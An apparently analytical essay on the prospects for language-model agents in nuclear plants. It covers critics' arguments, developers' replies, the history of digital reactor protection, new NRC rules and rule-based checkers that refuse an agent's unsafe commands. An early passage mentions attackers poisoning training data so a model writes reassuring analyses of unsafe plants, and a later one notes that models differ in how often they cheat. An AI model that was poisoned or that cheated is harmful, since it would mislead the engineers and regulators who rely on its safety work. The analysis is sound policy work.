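Other parts of their evidence are out of date or were weak from the start. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but the models had to answer from memory, whereas a tool like NIVA looks things up. They report that newer models hallucinate more, but the results from November 2026 contradict this. They also write that OpenAI has conceded that hallucinations can't be eliminated, but Kalai and colleagues call them inevitable only for base models. Finally, they compare accuracy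 on questions with the 95 to 99 percent reliability they say nuclear systems need. But a wrong answer in a draft is different from an equipment failure, and a shutdown system that worked only 99 percent of the time would barely reach SIL 2.

Their best argument would apply even to a model that made no errors. They see a licence application as the by-product of a process in which the people responsible for a plant work out what could go wrong and how to prevent it. A British regulatory principle requires companies to demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of the hazards. If a model writes the analysis and an engineer only approves it, the company may have a correct document but lack that understanding. Its staff would then be less prepared for an accident that the document doesn't cover.

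The argument has limits. A company can lose the same understanding by paying consultants to write its application, and much of the paperwork involves little reasoning about safety. An engineer who uses a model to find how other plants dealt with a hazard still has to do the analysis. A model could even add to the engineer's understanding by suggesting ten possible causes of a fault, nine irrelevant and one new. Graydon and Lehman doubt that text which merely resembles past arguments will reveal new ways in which a safety argument could be wrong. But engineers can easily discard useless suggestions, as long as they don't treat the list as complete. The case against using a model to draft the safety argument is therefore much stronger than the case against using one to search for material.

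Guerra and Khlaaf warn of two further dangers. An attacker could plant false information in a model's training data so that it produces a reassuring analysis of an unsafe plant. A model trained on confidential plant data could also leak knowledge useful for building nuclear weapons. Both support nuclear energy, according to the AI Now Institute. Guerra argues that it is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

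### What the developers answer

Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the nuclear industry has too few engineers to expand as planned without generative AI. Lauderdale said the aim is to help workers do more, not to replace them. According to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article, Lauderdale expects AI to stay out of decisions about plant operation in both the short and long term. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn's Vincent called the worry about AI in nuclear plants legitimate but said the company's software supports human judgement and gives staff more time for work that requires that judgement.

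These answers address the objection that a machine might take over the controls, but not the one about documents, because Guerra and Khlaaf already assume that a person reviews the model's work and doubt that the review is good enough. As for confidential data, Atomic Canyon's platform is designed to search a plant's private servers without leaking sensitive data, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This reduces the risk of a leak, but a false or outdated document on those servers could still mislead the model.

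Atomic Canyon considers existing benchmarks inadequate for the nuclear industry, so it is also working with Idaho National Laboratory on one for language models in nuclear work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Such a benchmark could measure how often a model finds the right record or misstates a limit. Testing the objection about review would require a different experiment. Qualified engineers would check safety documents drafted by colleagues and by a model, all containing deliberate mistakes, and researchers would count the mistakes the engineers miss.

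## What will decide when agents are given control?

No commercial reactor is known to have a language model at its controls, and the few forecasts of when one might mostly give no date. Trey Lauderdale, whose company developed NIVA, expects AI to stay out of operating decisions even in the long term. Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory expects it to assist in running reactors "eventually". People who disagree about the timing usually disagree about whether the main obstacle is the architecture of the models, a lack of evidence that agents are reliable, or the slow pace of institutions. A fourth view is that economic pressure will bring agents into plants before anyone has shown that they are safe.

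### Four views on timing

Sikka's statement that "there is no way they can be reliable" implies that plants must wait for a different kind of model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a similar view. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) wrote, "I seriously doubt that LLMs will ever yield the substrate we need." He argues that a language model mimics the words people use while doing a task without understanding, for example, what it means to delete a database, and that mistakes then accumulate over the many steps of an agent's work. Marcus wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and a model of the world.

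On 1 January 2025, Marcus also predicted that agents would be hyped all year but remain far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". Seven months later, he judged that he had been right, citing a benchmark on which agents failed at up to 70 percent of some tasks.

Agents have since improved a great deal without a change of architecture. The best models hallucinate far less on factual tests, and models of broadly the same design differ widely in how often they cheat. Marcus makes an exception for narrow uses, and choosing three set points within fixed limits is a very narrow job. A language model whose commands must pass a rule-based checker is already partly neurosymbolic, so even if Marcus is right about what a reliable agent needs, engineers may be able to build some of it around the model.

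On the second view, plant operators are waiting for evidence that agents are reliable. The 3/p rule applies to any system, so a new architecture would need as many failure-free tests as a language model does. A new architecture would shorten the wait only if people could inspect it in ways they can't inspect a language model. Good evidence from one environment may also not be enough for another, as Waymo found on California's freeways. But regulators don't always wait for proof, as Britain's certification of the Airbus A320 shows.

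The third view gives more weight to institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a more specific claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

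Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of that lag to safety, which makes their view hard to separate from the view about evidence. If a regulator does its job by refusing an agent because nobody has shown that it works, the missing evidence causes the delay. Kapoor and colleagues also think slow institutions can be wrong and should be reformed, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

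The demand for electricity is one reason to think economic pressure will decide when agents are given control. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies hope to get an additional 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. In 2025, they warned that this mismatch was pushing regulators to reconsider established safety principles, including the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable". On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed removing that rule from its regulations while keeping numerical dose limits. Power Magazine reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said America urgently needs more power for AI, data centres and industry.

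However, pressure to build reactors quickly can discourage companies from letting agents run them. A company in a hurry to get a licence has a reason to avoid an unfamiliar control system, which would give the regulator more to review. The incentive to replace operators with agents is much stronger for very small reactors, where staffing adds more to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Suppose that keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes five employees and costs $1 million a year. That adds about 13 cents per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor and about $25 for a 5-megawatt reactor.

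### How computers entered reactor protection

Nuclear plants have adopted a distrusted technology before, when they began using computers in protection systems. A computer can easily compare a pressure with a limit, so the architecture of computers didn't prevent this use. If adoption still took decades, something else must have caused the delay.

Digital computers started in less critical roles. In 1959, a Texaco refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, let one choose set points for its conventional controllers. By 1971, computers were regulating the power of a reactor at Pickering, near Toronto. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor that same year, so 1971 is a reasonable starting point for measuring the delay in using computers for protection.

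| Plant | Milestone in digital protection | Years after 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2 (United States) | Licensed in 1978 with computers that calculate some of the shutdown signals | 7 |
| Paluel 1 (France) | Connected to the grid in 1984 with microprocessors in its protection system | 13 |
| Darlington 2 (Canada) | Entered service in 1990 with software in both of its shutdown systems | 19 |
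| Sizewell B (Britain) | Started up in 1995 with a software-based main protection system | 24 |
| Oconee (United States) | Received approval in 2010 to replace its analog protection system with a digital one | 39 |

The Darlington reactor in Ontario was nearly ready before the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was satisfied with its shutdown software. Advised by the computer scientist David Parnas, the board would not rely on tests alone. One team wrote tables of what the software was required to do, another derived from the code tables of what it actually did, and a third compared the two. The work delayed the licence while the owner, Ontario Hydro, paid interest on the plant. The board then accepted the software for use but considered it too hard to maintain, so the company had to redesign it during the 1990s.

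Economic pressure was strong in this case. In response, Ontario Hydro put more people on the verification, and the regulator did not waive it. The same method would not work for a language model, because nobody can derive such tables from its billions of parameters.

The British instead reduced the reliability they had to demonstrate. The designers of Sizewell B originally wanted to claim that its main protection system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. After long arguments about whether anyone could justify this for software, they reduced the claim to one failure in 1,000. By the 3/p rule, that cuts the number of failure-free tests needed from 30,000 to 3,000. The weaker claim was acceptable because the plant had a second protection system for the more frequent faults, built from magnetic components without software. If the second system fails once in 10,000 demands, independently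 of the first, both fail together once in ten million.

Sizewell B is the most useful precedent for agents. Its designers required less of the software and relied more on a simpler system, rather than waiting for evidence to support the original claim. A company that wants to use an agent can do the same with a checker and an independent protection system, so when the evidence will be good enough depends partly on the design of the plant.

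Oconee, in South Carolina, was the first American plant to replace its whole analog protection system with a digital one. The NRC had approved the underlying German equipment for general use in 2000. In 2005 the plant's owner, Duke Energy, applied to install it. Duke replaced its application in 2008 and received approval in January 2010, and the first of the three reactors started using the system in 2011. The next large application was also slow, despite this precedent. Diablo Canyon in California applied for a digital replacement in 2011 and received approval in 2016.

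Only five of Oconee's 39 years passed between the first application and the approval. For most of the rest, nobody had applied. American plants had analog equipment that worked, and replacing it meant paying for an uncertain review. France, Canada and Britain, by contrast, were designing new reactors. The regulator may still have caused some of the earlier delay, since the prospect of a long review discourages applications.

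The table counts against the architectural explanation, because adoption of essentially the same technology took from 7 to 39 years. Evidence explains much of what happened at Darlington and Sizewell B, while institutions and a weak business case explain more of the delay at Oconee. Counting from 2023, when developers began connecting language models to tools on a large scale, the same range for language-model agents would run from 2030 to 2062. Five cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and all five involve protection, the hardest role to enter. Computers regulated the reactor at Pickering 19 years before software took over both shutdown systems at Darlington.

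### What the new American rules change

The NRC is rewriting its rules faster than at any time in decades, but it is still behind the schedule the president set. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the agency nine months to propose a wholesale revision and 18 months to finish it. The agency took 13 months to propose its main licensing package, and Nieh expected the commission to review the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, after the deadline.

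| Rule | Status | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | In force since 29 April 2026 | Staffing and automation in new reactors licensed under it |
| Part 57 | Proposed in May 2026 | Remote and autonomous operation of microreactors |
| Licensing package | Proposed on 1 July 2026 | Design, construction, siting, licence renewal and changes to plants |
| Rule on demonstration reactors | Final in October 2026 | Use of earlier government safety reviews in commercial applications |

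Part 53 does the most to allow automation, although its sections on operators and automation do not mention AI. It defines automation as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task" (eCFR, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, 2026). This definition is broad enough to include a language model. Applicants must explain which safety functions they assign to people, automation and the reactor's physical properties (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, 2026). They can also propose their own staffing levels, whereas the older rules set a minimum number of operators per shift.

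The new rule reserves several tasks for people. Licensed operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. They must also have access to an engineer with a degree or a professional licence for situations that procedures and training don't cover. An agent could help the engineer but could not fill the position.

Only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, and the NRC could not license an agent on its own. In its March 2026 replies to public comments, the NRC noted that the Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as "any individual" who manipulates a facility's controls. Congress would probably have to amend the act before software could hold a licence.

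The most important provision for agents covers load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions or signals. Part 53 permits this if an operator, an automated control system or a specially adjusted protection system can immediately refuse unsafe demands (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*, 2026). Any one of these is enough, so a person doesn't have to approve each change.

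Load following, in which a reactor changes its output on outside instruction, closely resembles an arrangement where one system proposes actions and another checks them. Suppose an agent at a grid operator requests that a reactor go from 300 to 150 megawatts in ten minutes, which is 15 megawatts a minute. If the reactor's limit is 5 megawatts a minute, the plant's own control system rejects the request. The definition of load following does not require the outside instruction to come from a person or conventional software. Cybersecurity rules would still apply, and the company would have to show that the control system rejects every request it should.

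Part 53 also creates a class of reactors that stay safe without any human action. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) requires a plant in this class to rely on safety features that plausible human errors cannot disable. Such a plant would probably tolerate many of an agent's errors too. But the requirement addresses human errors, and an agent might send a thousand commands in the time an operator takes to send one, so a company would have to analyse the agent's errors separately.

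Applicants under Part 53 have more freedom in design, but Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that they must still present a rigorous safety case and keep their risk analysis up to date for the life of the plant. An applicant with an agent in the control room would need a defensible estimate of how often the agent fails.

The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, which covers microreactors, goes further. Applicants could include features that enable off-site or autonomous operation, and staffing rules would reflect a smaller role for operators. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the NRC specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation by 15 June. Autonomous operation need not involve a language model, though. In many reactor designs, the chain reaction slows by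 itself as the fuel gets hotter, so a small reactor with a steady load may need only a simple controller.

The July package is much longer, at 553 pages, but has less to do with control. Neither the NRC's July 2026 announcement nor the account of the package's main measures in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* mentions AI in control. One measure could still matter indirectly, because it would let companies change a plant without prior approval if risk calculations show that the change makes accidents at most minimally more likely. To use this route for an agent, a company would have to quantify the agent's errors, and a weak estimate would be easy to challenge.

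Under another proposed measure, the NRC would review a company's process for validating the computer models that engineers use to analyse accidents, instead of reviewing each model. The proposal covers safety analysis, not control, but if regulators ever applied this approach to agents, a company could update an agent without a new licence review each time.

The October rule lets applicants for commercial licences build on safety reviews of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. The rule covers reactor designs and has no provision for AI. But if the Department of Energy authorised a demonstration reactor with an agent in its control system, a company might try to use that authorisation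 in its commercial application. The NRC requires applicants to account for any change in design, site or safety assumptions, so experience with an agent on a 1-megawatt test reactor would not automatically count for a reactor a hundred times larger.

None of these rules gives a language model control of a reactor. They remove some obstacles to automation in general, mainly for reactors that companies have yet to build. They also show that institutions can move quickly when politicians want them to, which weakens any forecast based on how slowly the NRC dealt with digital protection. Part 53, which Congress called for in 2019, took seven years, but the October rule was finished within 17 months of the executive order. In *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, who heads the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, welcomed many of the changes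 but called for guardrails and more openness about how the NRC makes its decisions.

### What holds agents back in each role

**Office and maintenance work.** Plants have already adopted assistants such as NIVA to save staff time. For documents that affect safety, the remaining constraint is a lack of evidence about how well people review a model's drafts. This constraint would loosen if an experiment showed that qualified engineers miss no more mistakes in a model's drafts than in their colleagues' drafts. Without such an experiment, companies may still extend these tools from searching records to writing safety analyses, simply because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

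**Advice to operators.** No American rule forbids a licensed operator from consulting an agent, and companies have announced products for this. The first constraint is again a lack of evidence, both about the agent's advice and about the decisions crews make with it. A simulator trial that included some wrong advice would reduce this constraint if working crews made fewer serious errors with the agent than without it. The trial would not require a new architecture or a change in the law, so it could take place within a year or two if a company and a regulator wanted it.

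When agents are given supervisory control will depend on the kind of plant. At existing American reactors, the first obstacle is the rule that a licensed operator must consent to changes in power, and there is little reason to challenge it because these reactors mostly run at full power. In a new reactor under Part 53, the provision on load following could remove this obstacle. The company would then need evidence that an automated system can refuse an agent's unsafe power requests. If the NRC approved a plant that accepts power requests from an agent and uses such a system to check them, that would show that both constraints had loosened.

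Gas-fired plants will probably give agents control earlier, since their operators need no federal licence and their accidents do less harm. But their owners lack a record of agents operating safely. If 35 plants ran the same agent for a year without a dangerous failure, they would accumulate about 307,000 hours, enough to support a claim that such failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The owners would also have to publish how often the checker refused a command, because the agent might have avoided accidents only by relying on the checker every day. Grid control rooms need similar evidence, but they have no safe state to fall back on and must use certified staff, so they are likely to require a person's approval for longer.

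**Direct control.** The first constraint is that there is no reason to use a language model. A conventional controller adjusts a valve many times a second at almost no cost, and engineers can analyse its behaviour mathematically. Architecture matters more here than in supervisory control, because a model that writes its reasoning one token at a time may be too slow. A faster chip could solve that without a new kind of model. The sign of a real change would be an agent outperforming a well-tuned conventional controller on a realistic plant simulator with sensor faults and strict time limits. Until then, a language model is more likely to help write or adjust the controller than to replace it.

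For protection functions, such as shutting down a reactor, the first constraint is the nature of the language model. Standards for the most important nuclear software require it to be verified against a complete specification, and no one knows how to do that for a language model. Sikka and Marcus therefore come closest to being right here, although the obstacle is verification, not the amount of computation a shutdown takes. More tests or a faster regulator would not be enough. The constraint would loosen if researchers found a way to trace a model's behaviour to written requirements and a nuclear regulator accepted that method for a shutdown function.
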